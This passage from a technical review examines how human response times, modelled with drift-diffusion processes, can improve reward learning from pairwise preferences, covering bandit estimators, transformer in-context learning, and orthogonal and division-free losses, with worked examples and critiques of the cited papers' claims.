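An indifferent person takes b² seconds on average to decide, so the mean boundary in the food-risk data corresponds to about 2.1 seconds of deliberation. Across individuals, boundaries ranged from 0.72 to 2.47 and non-decision times from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds.

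The researchers then used each participant's fitted model to simulate that person's answers to the bandit program's questions. They ran 300 simulations per participant for each method and time budget, with budgets from 50 seconds for the yes-or-no snack dataset to 5,000 seconds for the food-risk dataset. On all three datasets, the choice-plus-time estimator picked the wrong option less often than the choice-only estimator. Favoring close comparisons made the choice-only estimator worse in these simulations, because the program now had to estimate which comparisons were close and the slower answers used up more of the time budget.

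They also tried an older formula that recovers v itself from the square root of the product of bv and v/b, as in the separation of caution from preference strength above. It did well less consistently than the plain ratio. This is unsurprising, because the formula needs an estimate of bv from the choices, and that estimate is infinite when the answers are unanimous. In those cases they had to substitute an arbitrary finite value.

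These are good results, but a DDM generated every answer and response time in the bandit tests. The tests show that the estimator would help if people followed the model with realistic boundaries and preferences. They can't show how well it would work when people get distracted or change their minds, and the researchers name unreliable response times in crowdsourced work as a limitation.

Using raw response times, without subtracting non-decision time, hardly affected how often the program found the best option, but finding the best option requires only a correct ranking. With the average food-risk parameters, adding a constant 0.75 seconds to every response time makes a drift of 3 look only 1.9 times as strong as a drift of 1, when it is actually three times as strong. A reward function learned from such ratios could rank the options correctly and still misjudge a gamble between them.

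### What later work changed

The main practical weakness is that each comparison must be repeated. Developers who train language models usually collect answers to many different comparisons, and 10,000 answers cover only 1,000 comparisons if ten people must answer each.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, object that the 2024 guarantee holds only as the number of answers to each comparison goes to infinity, and that it depends on the fastest comparison in the dataset. Their estimator works with one answer per comparison and with questions the developer did not select, and its guarantee averages over the comparisons instead of taking the worst. It also extends to non-linear reward functions such as neural networks.

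In their 2025 paper, Echenique and colleagues avoid the division. They minimise the average of T·g²/2 − Z·g, where g is the model's prediction of v/b for a comparison. The minimum is at g = E[Z]/E[T], so the developer needs neither repeated answers nor the unreliable individual ratio Z/T. When the reward is linear and answers are repeated, this amounts to the regression on ratios with each comparison weighted by its total response time, K·T̄, instead of by K, so fast comparisons, whose ratios are the noisiest, count for less.

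Sun and colleagues kept the averaging and gave the ratios to a transformer, so that it could adapt to a new annotator type without retraining. All of these methods still assume that the annotators whose answers they pool share a reward function. Echenique and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2026 paper on anonymous annotators.

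## Encoding choices and times as input to a transformer

Sun and colleagues train one transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on many annotator types so that they don't have to retrain it for each new one. After training, they give it a few answers from a new type, and it has to use them to predict that type's other preferences.

In-context learning means that a model receives solved examples followed by an unsolved one and fills in the missing answer without any change to its parameters. The input here is a matrix of numbers rather than text. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes the common explanation that the network in effect runs a learning algorithm on the examples. Under this explanation, the layout of the input matters a good deal, because some calculations are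 easy for the network in one layout and impossible in another.

### One column per comparison

In the choice-only version, each column of the matrix describes one comparison, with the features φ(x) and φ(y) and the choice Z. A fixed linear step replaces the two sets of features with their difference, ψ = φ(x) − φ(y), and keeps Z below it. With d features and N answered comparisons, the result has d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns. The extra column is the query, which has a ψ but no Z because the model must predict the choice. *In-context classification* (2026), which analyses a closely related model, puts a zero in place of the missing Z.

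To add response times, Sun and colleagues assume that K annotators of one type all answer the same N comparisons. Each annotator's matrix gets another row for the response times, T. The K matrices have identical features, so averaging them entry by entry changes only the choices and times, which become Z̄ and T̄. The model's prediction uses the ratio Z̄/T̄. The choices and times have to be averaged before dividing because the mean of the individual ratios converges to the wrong number.

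Take the earlier weights θ = (2, 0.5) for accuracy and brevity, with b = 1/2. In the first comparison, x is one unit more accurate and one unit briefer than y, so v = 2.5. In the second, x is one unit more accurate but one unit less brief, so v = 1.5. One annotator might choose x after 0.14 units of time in the first and y after 0.31 in the second. With so many annotators that the noise disappears, the formulas for E[Z] and E[T] give this averaged matrix:

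| Row | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brevity difference | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average choice Z̄ | 0.848 | 0.635 | unknown |
| Average time T̄ | 0.170 | 0.212 | unknown |

The ratios for the two answered comparisons are 5 and 3. The options in the query are equally accurate and x is one unit briefer, so the true difference in reward is 0.5 and the correct ratio v/b is 1.

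### How linear attention makes a prediction

A transformer's attention layer updates each column by adding information from the other columns, weighted by how well each one matches the column being updated. Standard transformers pass the matching scores through a softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. In their theory, Sun and colleagues use a single layer without the softmax, which is called linear attention. They also set most of the layer's parameters to zero, so that only the feature differences affect the matching and only the answers pass from one column to another. This leaves one d × d matrix U to learn.

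With choices alone, the layer's prediction for the query ψ_q is

P(Z_q = +1) = σ( (1/N) Σ_l Z_l · ψ_lᵀ U ψ_q ),

where Σ_l is a sum over the answered comparisons. It is a kind of vote. A comparison that resembles the query counts in favour of the same answer, and one that points the opposite way counts against it. The version with times replaces Z_l with the ratio R_l = Z̄_l/T̄_l and drops the σ, so that it predicts the query's ratio:

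R̂_q = (1/N) Σ_l R_l · ψ_lᵀ U ψ_q.

If U is the identity matrix in the example, multiplying each ratio by its feature difference and averaging gives ½·[5·(1, 1) + 3·(1, −1)] = (4, 1), which equals θ/b. The query's feature difference is (0, 1), so the prediction is 1, which is correct.

The paper's matrix keeps Z̄ and T̄ in separate rows, but the prediction formula uses their quotient. A linear-attention layer can't compute that quotient. It only multiplies and adds the entries of its input, so its output is a polynomial in them, and no polynomial equals Z̄/T̄ over a range of times. For the formula to hold, the developer has to divide first and give the layer one row of ratios. An ordinary transformer also has small non-linear networks between its attention layers, which could learn to approximate the division. Sun and colleagues also test GPT-2, a transformer of this kind, but do not say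 whether its input had separate rows or ratios.

### What training converges to

The training data covers many annotator types, each with its own θ. Each prompt contains N answered comparisons from one type, and the model predicts another answer from the same type. In the choice-only version, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. The version with times minimises the squared difference between R̂_q and the query's actual ratio.

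The second loss has a simple limit. Write Σ, without a subscript, for the average of ψψᵀ over the comparisons. This matrix records how much each feature difference varies and how they vary together. As N and K grow, the average of R_l ψ_l approaches Σθ/b, so the prediction approaches θᵀΣUψ_q/b. The target is θᵀψ_q/b. These agree for every θ and every query if ΣU is the identity matrix, so the best U is

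U* = Σ⁻¹.

Sun and colleagues prove that this is the only minimum, provided that the features and the training types vary in every direction. θ doesn't appear in U*, so models trained on two different populations of types end up with the same U. In the limit, they therefore work for types that neither population contained.

With finite data, suppose the new type has answered M comparisons, with K annotators behind each average. The paper bounds the mean squared error of the predicted ratio by a constant times

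1/M + 1/N + 1/K + 1/√(NK).

The last term is redundant, since 1/√(NK) is never more than the average of 1/N and 1/K. The bound is small only when the other three terms are all small. Longer prompts don't make up for a small K, because ratios based on few annotators are noisy and biased. The constant depends on the new type's θ, so the guarantee covers arbitrary preferences but allows larger errors for stronger preferences.

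The developer therefore doesn't have to retrain the model to adapt it to a new type of annotator, but still needs many annotations. With M = 16 and K = 10, ten people of the new type have to give 16 answers each, 160 in total, and someone has to know in advance that these people are of the same type.

The 1/M term remains even if every ratio is exact. Suppose we add a third comparison to the example, again with ψ = (1, −1) and an exact ratio of 3. The average of R_l ψ_l becomes (3.67, −0.33), and the predicted ratio for the query falls from 1 to −0.33, so the model now predicts that annotators prefer the longer response. The error arises because U reflects the mix of comparisons seen in training, where the two features were uncorrelated, while the prompt has too many comparisons of one kind. The linear regression on ratios from the previous section uses the prompt's own mix and still gets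 exactly (4, 1). For linear rewards with known features, that regression takes little compute to repeat for each new type, so it is an obvious benchmark for the transformer, but Sun and colleagues don't report it.

The model can adapt to new people only if they answer the same kinds of question as in training. More data does not fix a lasting change in the comparisons. If the variance of accuracy differences is four times as large for the new type as it was in training, the model's estimate converges to (16, 1) instead of (4, 1), giving accuracy sixteen times the weight of brevity. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) reports the same weakness in ordinary regression: linear attention trained on one fixed distribution of features fails on problems that least squares handles well. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian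 Mixtures* (2024) likewise requires the same covariance in training and testing.

### What the impossibility result proves

Sun and colleagues argue that response times are necessary for adapting to unseen reward functions. They write that adapting from choices alone is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data", but their proof supports a much narrower claim.

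In the choice-only model, the answered comparisons affect the prediction only through the average of Z_l ψ_l. For a long prompt and b = 1/2, this average approaches

μ(θ) = E[ tanh(θ·ψ/2) ψ ].

The model predicts log-odds of μ(θ)ᵀUψ_q, while the true log-odds are θᵀψ_q. For these to match for every type, U would have to map μ(θ) back to θ. In general no U can, because μ(θ) contains a tanh and U is linear.

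The proof uses an example with a single feature whose difference ψ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then μ(θ) = tanh(θ/2), and a correct prediction requires U = θ/tanh(θ/2). This is close to 2 for weak preferences and close to |θ| for strong ones, so no single value of U is right for every θ. The training types are distributed so that the probability of choosing x is uniform between 0 and 1. The published calculation contains a stray factor of ½, which does not affect the conclusion. With the factor corrected, training converges to a U of about 2.60, and we can calculate what the model predicts with unlimited data when ψ = +1.

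| θ | True chance of choosing x | Choice-only prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 77% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 93.1% |

The model's predicted probabilities never exceed about 93%, and they are exactly right only when θ is 0 or close to ±2. More data does not fix this failure.

But the model still predicts the more likely answer every time, so in this example the error in its probabilities doesn't reduce its accuracy, the share of answers it predicts correctly. The experiments measure accuracy, whereas the theorem is about the distance between predicted and true probabilities.

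With more features, a linear readout can also get the answer wrong. Suppose two feature differences are independently +1 or −1, and θ is again (2, 0.5). Then μ(θ) = (0.742, 0.107), so accuracy appears to matter about seven times as much as brevity, when it actually matters four times as much. This happens because the tanh shrinks the larger weight proportionally less than the smaller one. If the training types treat the two features symmetrically, U is a multiple of the identity matrix and can't correct the ratio. The model therefore predicts that annotators reject a response that is slightly less accurate and much briefer, with ψ = (−0.2, 1), although its true advantage is +0.1.

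The loss of accuracy depends on the features. If ψ is normally distributed around zero, μ(θ) is always a multiple of Σθ, so tanh changes its length but not its direction. A U proportional to Σ⁻¹ would then rank every pair correctly. *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* finds a case in which one linear-attention layer does better still, matching the optimal logistic regression in the limit. In that case, the features of each class are normally distributed around the class's own mean, and the average of label times features is linear in the correct weights. Sun and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the features don't depend on the annotator type.

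None of this shows that the choices lack the necessary information. In the one-feature example, anyone can recover θ by computing 2·artanh(μ). More generally, take two different sets of weights, θ and θ′. Then

(θ − θ′)·(μ(θ) − μ(θ′)) = E[ (θ·ψ − θ′·ψ)(tanh(θ·ψ/2) − tanh(θ′·ψ/2)) ].

Since tanh is increasing, the two brackets on the right always have the same sign. The expectation is therefore positive as long as ψ varies in every direction, so μ(θ) can't equal μ(θ′). Unlimited choice data can always distinguish different reward functions. The paper's assumptions rule out two suggestions in its geometric discussion: that different weights may become indistinguishable, and that μ(θ) typically covers only a low-dimensional surface.

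Logistic regression routinely extracts this information. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, it recovers 2bθ, which equals θ under Sun and colleagues' assumption that b = 1/2. The recovered value predicts the preferred option whatever b is.

Transformers can also run logistic regression in context. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that do so with nearly the smallest possible prediction error, under standard statistical conditions. Zhang and Cao give a more explicit construction, which replaces each column with the product Zψ and reserves part of the last column for a running estimate of θ. Each softmax attention layer then performs one step of normalised gradient descent, which moves the estimate in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They train one layer to imitate a single step and apply it repeatedly. Their guarantee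 also covers types outside the training distribution, but their simulated annotators always choose the better option, and the method recovers only the direction of θ.

Other researchers have built systems that learn from choices in context. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* trains a language model to adjust to a user's feedback during use. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* steers a reward model with preference demonstrations under the Bradley–Terry model.

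The last section of Sun and colleagues' paper says that linear attention cannot decode choices for every possible type, and a similar conclusion is defensible here. Response times replace a tanh with a straight line, so a very simple network is enough. They also help when data is limited and preferences are strong, because choices then carry very little information.

Sun and colleagues also assume b = 1/2 for everyone and remark that any other boundary can be absorbed into θ. That works for choices, which depend on 2bθ, but with times it also requires dividing every response time by 4b². Without that adjustment, if two types share the same θ but one has b = 1 and the other b = 1/2, the model's output for the more cautious type (b = 1) is half as large. This doesn't change the predicted choices, but it makes the two types' preferences appear to differ in strength.

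### Results on simulated and human data

The first experiment uses simulated annotators. Sun and colleagues drew the training types from a mixture of two normal distributions and the unfamiliar types from a third. They generated choices and response times by running the drift-diffusion process K times for each comparison. They then trained a linear-attention model and GPT-2, an early language-model architecture with 124 million parameters, each with and without response times. "Familiar" in the table means the test type came from the training distribution.

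| Model | Test types | Accuracy, choices only | Accuracy, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Familiar | 0.936 | 0.878 |
| Linear attention | Unfamiliar | 0.783 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2 | Familiar | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| GPT-2 | Unfamiliar | 0.694 | 0.875 |

Including response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar types by 11 percentage points for linear attention and 18 for GPT-2, but lowered it on familiar types by 6 and 2 points, respectively. Based on these results, a developer who expects new annotators to resemble the old ones would do better to leave the times out.

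The theory probably explains both changes. With choices alone, the best U is a compromise fitted to the types in training, which helps with those types and hurts with others. With response times, U tends towards Σ⁻¹ whatever the types. The loss functions may also contribute to the drop in accuracy on familiar types. The choice-only model is trained directly on the choices it has to predict, while the other model is trained to match ratios. Its squared error gives most weight to large ratios, which come from strong preferences and fast answers, and matching these exactly does little for accuracy.

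It is less clear how much of the gain on unfamiliar types comes from the response times. The version with times uses averages over K annotators. The paper doesn't report K or whether the choice-only version also received averages or just one choice per comparison. If it received single choices, it had less choice data as well as no times. A model trained on averaged choices without times would settle this. So would a logistic regression fitted to the same choices, which would show how much can be learned from an unfamiliar type's choices with a nonlinear readout.

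Sun and colleagues take GPT-2's poor result without response times as evidence that the problem is the choices, not the limited capacity of linear attention. But GPT-2 did worse than linear attention on unfamiliar types, although it should be better at non-linear calculations. A flexible network trained on two clusters of types may learn to recognise the clusters instead of learning a general method. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies this possibility by training transformers on tasks from one part of the task space and testing them on the rest. Training GPT-2 on a much wider range of θ would show whether its failure came from the choices or the training set.

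The second experiment uses the food-risk data, and its features are based on each participant's own ratings. Sun and colleagues held out a small group of the 42 participants as a new type and trained GPT-2 on the others. They varied M, the number of answered comparisons in the test prompt. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Test participants | Input | M = 4 | M = 8 | M = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
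| Familiar | Choices only | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.675 |
| Familiar | Choices and times | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| Unfamiliar | Choices only | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| Unfamiliar | Choices and times | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.705 |

Including response times improved accuracy in every column, even for familiar participants. For unfamiliar participants, the gain grew from about 2 points at M = 4 to 7 at M = 16, where the model with times was nearly as accurate as it was for familiar ones. At M = 4, it was noticeably less accurate for unfamiliar participants, and this gap was slightly larger with times than without. These results are encouraging because the answers came from people rather than a simulation, but they rest on one small dataset and a handful of held-out participants.

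The held-out participants are a "type" because the researchers grouped them. The paper reports no check that they share a θ, and it doesn't give the group's size or how it was chosen. A shared θ is more plausible here than it sounds, because the features are each person's own ratings, so people with opposite tastes in food can have the same θ.

Two participants who see the same foods usually rate them differently, so their feature differences ψ differ and their answers don't belong in the same column. The method averages K answers to one ψ, but the paper doesn't explain how it did this for the food-risk data. If each column held one person's answer, its ratio would have the bias that averaging is meant to remove. A participant who uses the whole scale from −10 to 10 also has a different Σ from one who stays near the middle, so the guarantee based on Σ⁻¹ would not apply.

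Participants also varied widely in caution. With the boundaries fitted in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, an indifferent participant's mean decision time would range from about half a second to six seconds. Sun and colleagues also do not mention subtracting non-decision time. The accuracy gain shows that times can be useful to GPT-2 despite these departures from the diffusion model, but not that the group shares a reward function or that GPT-2 recovered one. If the group's members disagree, the averaged answers describe a mixture of their preferences, which requires a different analysis.

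### Other ways to arrange the input

Sun and colleagues test only the averaged layout. Apparently, no published experiment has compared the reward functions a transformer learns from the same choices and times in several layouts. The discussion below relies on the mathematics and on work with related aims.

Alternatively, K answers to one comparison can occupy K columns, one per annotator. If the annotators share θ and a known b, this gains nothing in principle, because the probability of their answers depends on v only through the sum of the choices and the sum of the times, and averages preserve both. Separate columns become valuable when annotators differ, since an average doesn't show whether a long T̄ came from five hesitant people or from one who stepped away.

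Separate columns also allow comparisons with only one answer each, but not with a row of individual ratios, which a linear layer would average into the wrong number. There is a way around this. Multiply each feature difference by √T and divide each choice by √T. Least squares on the new columns minimises the sum of

(Z/√T − √T·w·ψ)² = T(w·ψ)² − 2Z(w·ψ) + 1/T.

Apart from the last term, which doesn't involve w, this is twice the loss that Echenique and colleagues use to avoid division. A single layer with a fixed U still couldn't minimize it for every type, because the average of Tψψᵀ depends on θ. Several layers might, since Zhang and Cao cite constructions in which each layer performs one step of gradient descent for least squares. Nobody seems to have tried this for reward learning.

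Cognitive scientists already give neural networks individual response times, though not to learn a reward function. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024), a network trained on simulated data estimates the parameters of a drift-diffusion model from a table of 120 trials. Each row gives one trial's response time, a marker for missing data, the experimental condition and the kind of stimulus. The network uses a Set Transformer, which ignores the order of the rows. In checks on simulated data, its estimates were well calibrated for every parameter except one, which it sometimes overestimated. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) compares a similar network, which learns its own three summaries of the trials, with an older method that always uses the proportion of correct answers and the mean and variance of the response times for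 those answers.

These networks have the non-linear parts that linear attention lacks, so the researchers don't have to divide anything beforehand. But the networks estimate one person's drifts and boundaries in a fixed task, not a reward function that extends to new options. They ignore the order of the comparisons, which makes sense when the comparisons are independent. Linear attention also ignores order because its prediction is a sum over columns, while GPT-2 processes columns in sequence and has to learn that their order is irrelevant.

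A developer could also add an annotator identifier to each column. If several columns share an identifier, the network can in principle estimate how slow or cautious that person is and adjust for it. However, an identifier gives the network no information about a person it has never encountered. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) makes this point about reward models that take the user as an input. They can predict how the raters they were fitted to will judge new responses, but they can't extrapolate to other people.

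*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses two kinds of text prompts for a language model. One identifies the annotator to imitate by number. The other supplies 50 of that annotator's earlier labels and explanations, which a new annotator could also provide. Neither includes response times.

The remaining option is text, which doesn't require the developer to choose features. The best-known example is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Each of Centaur's prompts describes one participant's whole session in words, including the instructions, what the participant saw and which option they chose. The training data covers about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

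Binz and colleagues used response times only after training Centaur, never as input to the model. They calculated how uncertain Centaur was about each choice and fitted a regression that predicted nearly four million recorded times from this uncertainty. The regression, which also allowed for differences between groups in the data, explained 58% of the variation, compared with 40% for the language model before training. People were slower on choices that were harder for Centaur to predict. A reward learner would use this link in the other direction, inferring the strength of a preference from the response time.

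It is an open question whether a language model would make good use of response times written as text. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) shows that models of this kind use numbers and descriptions in the prompt. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Centaur's data, then replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The study divides the prompt into instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices, with no category for response times.

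Text also takes up far more space than a column of numbers. The median session in Centaur's training data is 4,183 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one. With text, the network would have to learn to do division from the digits, which a developer can do in advance.

The Psych-201 dataset could be used to test whether response times help a transformer predict people's choices. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced it as a successor to Centaur's training data. The paper also found that turning a language model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour, so a model without that training would be a better starting point. Psych-201's instructions for contributors put the choices in the text and allow an optional, separate list of response times in milliseconds, one for each choice. For experiments that include the list,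 a researcher could insert each time after its choice, train one model with the times and one without, and compare how well they predict new participants' choices.

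## Fitting a shared reward model when each comparison is answered once

Sun and colleagues' method computes a ratio of averages, so it requires K annotators for every comparison. When each comparison is answered only once, E[Z] and E[T] must each be estimated from a single noisy observation. A developer can still pool information across comparisons by fitting one function g that predicts the ratio v/b for any pair of options. Two methods published in 2025 do this, and both assume that all the answers come from one reward function.

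### A loss that never divides by a response time

In their 2025 paper, Echenique and colleagues choose g to minimise the average, over all answers, of

½·T·g² − Z·g.

For one comparison, averaged over all the answers that annotators might give, the expected loss is ½·E[T]·g² − E[Z]·g. Its derivative with respect to g is E[T]·g − E[Z], which is zero at g = E[Z]/E[T]. This point is a minimum because the second derivative, E[T], is positive. The loss is linear in Z and T, so taking the expectation replaces them with their means, and the bias of the individual ratio Z/T does not arise.

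Fitting to an answer raises g when Z − T·g is positive and lowers it when Z − T·g is negative. Suppose the model predicts g = 5 and the annotator chooses x, so Z = 1. If they took 0.1 units of time, Z − T·g = 0.5 and the fit raises g. If they took 0.3 units, the value is −0.5. The fit then lowers g, even though the annotator chose the option the model favours, because they answered more slowly than someone with such a strong preference should.

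The argument requires that the true ratio is finite and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces it for every comparison. If no setting does, the fit returns the function the model can represent with the smallest squared error from the true ratio, weighted by mean response time. Comparisons between options with nearly equal rewards therefore count most, because they take longest on average.

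None of this relies on the DDM, so a researcher can use the same loss with the ratio implied by another decision model, such as a race model, in which each option gathers evidence separately and the first to reach a threshold is chosen. Under the DDM, the loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by b², apart from terms that don't involve v, so minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation.

The loss can also allow for people starting out leaning towards one option, a possibility Ratcliff and Rouder added to the basic DDM in 1998, but only if these leanings average zero. The running total of evidence then still has an average of v·E[T] when it stops, so E[Z]/E[T] is still v/b. Unlike maximum likelihood, this loss doesn't require the distribution of starting points. A developer can make a bias towards the left-hand option average zero by randomising positions, but this doesn't work for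 a bias towards longer responses.

For linear rewards, g = w·ψ with w = θ/b, and a program can fit w one answer at a time. After each answer it adds λ(Z − T·w·ψ)ψ to w, where λ is a small fixed step size, and at the end it averages all the values of w. Echenique and colleagues prove that after n answers the expected squared error in the predicted drift is at most a constant divided by n. The constant grows with the number of features and the size of θ, but it stays bounded when some combinations of features are rare in the data. They note in their 2026 paper that the theorem assumes the boundary b is known. If b is unknown, the same fit still gives θ/b.

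Logistic regression on the choices alone also achieves the 1/n rate. The two methods differ in the constant, which can become very large for logistic regression when preferences are strong.

The guarantee is weaker for non-linear rewards. The loss may have several local minima, so training may not find the best one. Even if it does, the proven bound on the excess loss shrinks only like log(n)/√n for the simple non-linear functions in the paper's example.

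Echenique and colleagues tested this loss on choices between money now and money later, fitting a separate model to each of 100 people. The DDM fitted to choices and times got 6.3% of about 40 predictions per person wrong, compared with 7.5% for the DDM fitted to choices alone and 12.2% for a race model. Using times therefore reduced errors by about half a mistake per person. The comparison tests the loss on real answers, but it doesn't test pooling annotators, because each model used only one person's answers.

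The fitted models predicted response times less well than the reported figure suggests. About 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the mean predicted for each question. Under the DDM's formulas, at most about 83% should, so real times varied less than the fitted models implied. Non-decision time is a possible reason, because it raises the average recorded time, which the researchers used to estimate b, without adding much variation.

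Including response times also raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90% of participants, which means more weight on delayed money. If the DDM were exactly right, the fits with and without response times would estimate the same trade-off between money and delay. A shift in one direction for nearly everyone suggests that the DDM isn't exactly right, although bias from small samples could contribute.

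### Why a squared error needs the expected time

Sawarni and colleagues start from the same identity, written as E[Z] = g·E[T]. One way to use this identity is to choose g to minimise the squared error (Z − g·E[T])², but that requires E[T], which nobody observes when each comparison is answered only once.

Using the recorded time T in place of its mean E[T] biases the fit. The average of (Z − g·T)² is smallest at g = E[Z]·E[T]/E[T²], which is the correct ratio, E[Z]/E[T], multiplied by E[T]²/E[T²]. For b = 1/2, this factor is 0.61 at v = 1 and 0.75 at v = 6, so the fit shrinks weak preferences more than strong ones. The previous method's loss avoids this problem because it contains T but not T².

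The developer therefore has to learn a second function, t̂, that predicts the mean response time for each comparison. Statisticians call this a nuisance function because it is needed only to estimate the reward. It can be harder to learn than the reward because the mean time, (b/v)·tanh(bv), is nonlinear in the features even if v is linear.

Errors in t̂ carry over to the estimated reward. If t̂ is 10% too high for a comparison, minimising (Z − g·t̂)² makes g about 9% too low. *Rank-Learner* (2026), which applies related methods to ranking treatment effects, calls this plug-in bias. It describes a common remedy, which is adding a correction term to the simple loss to cancel the effect of small errors in the nuisance functions.

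In their slides for NeurIPS 2025, Sawarni and colleagues explain that they did not use maximum likelihood because the density of the response time is an infinite series, which they consider intractable. The basic DDM can still be fitted by maximum likelihood, because the series is the factor f0(t) in the joint density and doesn't involve v. It therefore drops out of the fit, leaving the loss that Echenique and colleagues use.

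### The orthogonal loss

The corrected loss of Sawarni and colleagues uses t̂ together with a rough first estimate of v/b, written ĝ here. The final function g minimises the average of

(Z − (T − t̂)·ĝ − t̂·g)².

The new term, (T − t̂)·ĝ, compares the recorded time with the predicted one. If t̂ is too high on average, T − t̂ is negative on average, and the term offsets the resulting error in t̂·g.

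The size of the remaining error follows from a short calculation. Let t* and g* be the true mean time and ratio for a comparison, so that E[Z] = g*·t*. Suppose t̂ = t* + δ and ĝ = g* + ε. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

t̂·g = E[Z] − (t* − t̂)·ĝ = g*·t* + δ·(g* + ε) = g*·t̂ + δε,

and therefore

g = g* + δε/t̂.

The error contains only the product of the two first-stage errors. Without the correction, the error would be −g*·δ/t̂, which is proportional to δ. At v = 6 and b = 1/2, the true ratio is 12. If t̂ is 10% too high and ĝ is 10% too low, the uncorrected loss gives 10.9 and the corrected one gives 11.9.

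A loss is Neyman-orthogonal if, near the true values, a small error in a nuisance function doesn't change the slope of the expected loss L with respect to g, to first order. The mixed second derivatives ∂²L/∂g∂t̂ and ∂²L/∂g∂ĝ are both zero there. The minimum therefore barely moves unless the errors are large enough for their products to matter.

A developer can train the reward model as follows.

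1. Split the answers into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit ĝ to the choices with the usual logistic loss, and fit t̂ to the response times by least squares.
3. On the second half, hold ĝ and t̂ fixed and minimise the orthogonal loss over g.

The split keeps the errors in ĝ and t̂ independent of the noise in the answers used for the last step, but it leaves only half the data for that step. Cross-fitting lets the last step use all the answers by dividing them into several parts and, for each part, using ĝ and t̂ fitted to the other parts. A developer can also reuse all the data in both stages, but the paper's guarantee is then weaker.

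First-stage estimates can be fairly crude. For linear rewards, it is enough that the error in t̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) and the product of the two errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). With n = 10,000 answers, these powers are 0.1 and 0.01.

If b is known, the developer can skip the separate model of response times and calculate t̂ from the first-stage reward with the formula for E[T]. If b is unknown, the logistic fit recovers only bv, which can't be used as an estimate of v/b. In that case, Sawarni and colleagues replace ĝ with ŷ/t̂, where ŷ is an estimate of E[Z], and show that the loss is still orthogonal.

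Their loss doesn't support their further claim that a mistake about non-decision time has only a second-order effect. If every recorded time contains an extra amount c, the first stage learns t* + c. The difference between the recorded and predicted times is then zero on average, so the correction does nothing, and the fit converges to E[Z]/(t* + c). If c is a tenth of the mean decision time, the estimate is 9% too low, the same error as with the uncorrected loss. The loss of Echenique and colleagues has the same weakness.

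### What happens when preferences are strong

For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues derive the variance of the estimated weights when n is large. With choices alone, the variance is the inverse of b²·E[(1 − tanh²(bv))ψψᵀ], divided by n. With the orthogonal loss, it is

A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, where A = E[t*²ψψᵀ] and B = E[t*³ψψᵀ].

The difference arises because the terms shrink at different rates as θ grows. The factor 1 − tanh²(bv) is close to 4e^(−2bv) for large v, so its inverse grows exponentially. The mean time t* falls only like b/v. With one feature whose difference is always +1 or −1, the orthogonal variance is 1/(n·t*), or about v/(bn), which grows linearly. The table shows n times the variance in this case, calculated for b = 1/2.

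| θ | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 22 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 405 | 12 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 20 |

At θ = 10, a developer using only choices would need about 1,100 times as many answers to reach the same precision. The paper also proves that, in large samples, the orthogonal estimator never has higher variance than the choice-only estimator. The 2024 bandit analysis showed a clear advantage only for strong preferences.

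The growth is exponential only when nearly all the comparisons are lopsided. If the feature difference in the example is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, some comparisons are always close. At θ = 10, the choice-only figure is about 610 instead of 22,000, and the orthogonal figure is about 49. Doubling θ multiplies the choice-only figure by eight. Response times still help a lot, but developers shouldn't expect an exponential gain if their dataset has a good mix of close and easy comparisons.

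Strong preferences can also make the orthogonal method less accurate through its first stage, which fits ĝ to choices alone. The error in ĝ has a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. This error is multiplied by the error in t̂ in the final estimate, so its effect shrinks faster than the main error as n grows, and an accurate t̂ limits it. When preferences are strong, learning t̂ from the recorded times therefore seems safer than calculating it from ĝ.

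The simpler loss of Echenique and colleagues has no first stage. Under the DDM with linear rewards, minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation, so in large samples it is at least as precise as the orthogonal estimator. Suppose there is one feature, b = 1/2, and half the comparisons have v = 1 and half have v = 6. By the formulas above, the orthogonal estimator then needs about 17% more answers for the same precision, because it gives too much weight to the slow comparisons.

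The case for the orthogonal loss is stronger for complex reward functions. For some of them, the bound on its squared error shrinks at about log(n)/n if the first stage is accurate enough, while the bound for the simpler loss shrinks at about log(n)/√n. But these are only upper bounds, and neither paper compares the two methods in an experiment.

### Tests with linear and neural reward models

Sawarni and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment, all with choices and response times simulated from the DDM. In each, they compared the logistic loss on choices, the uncorrected squared error and the orthogonal loss.

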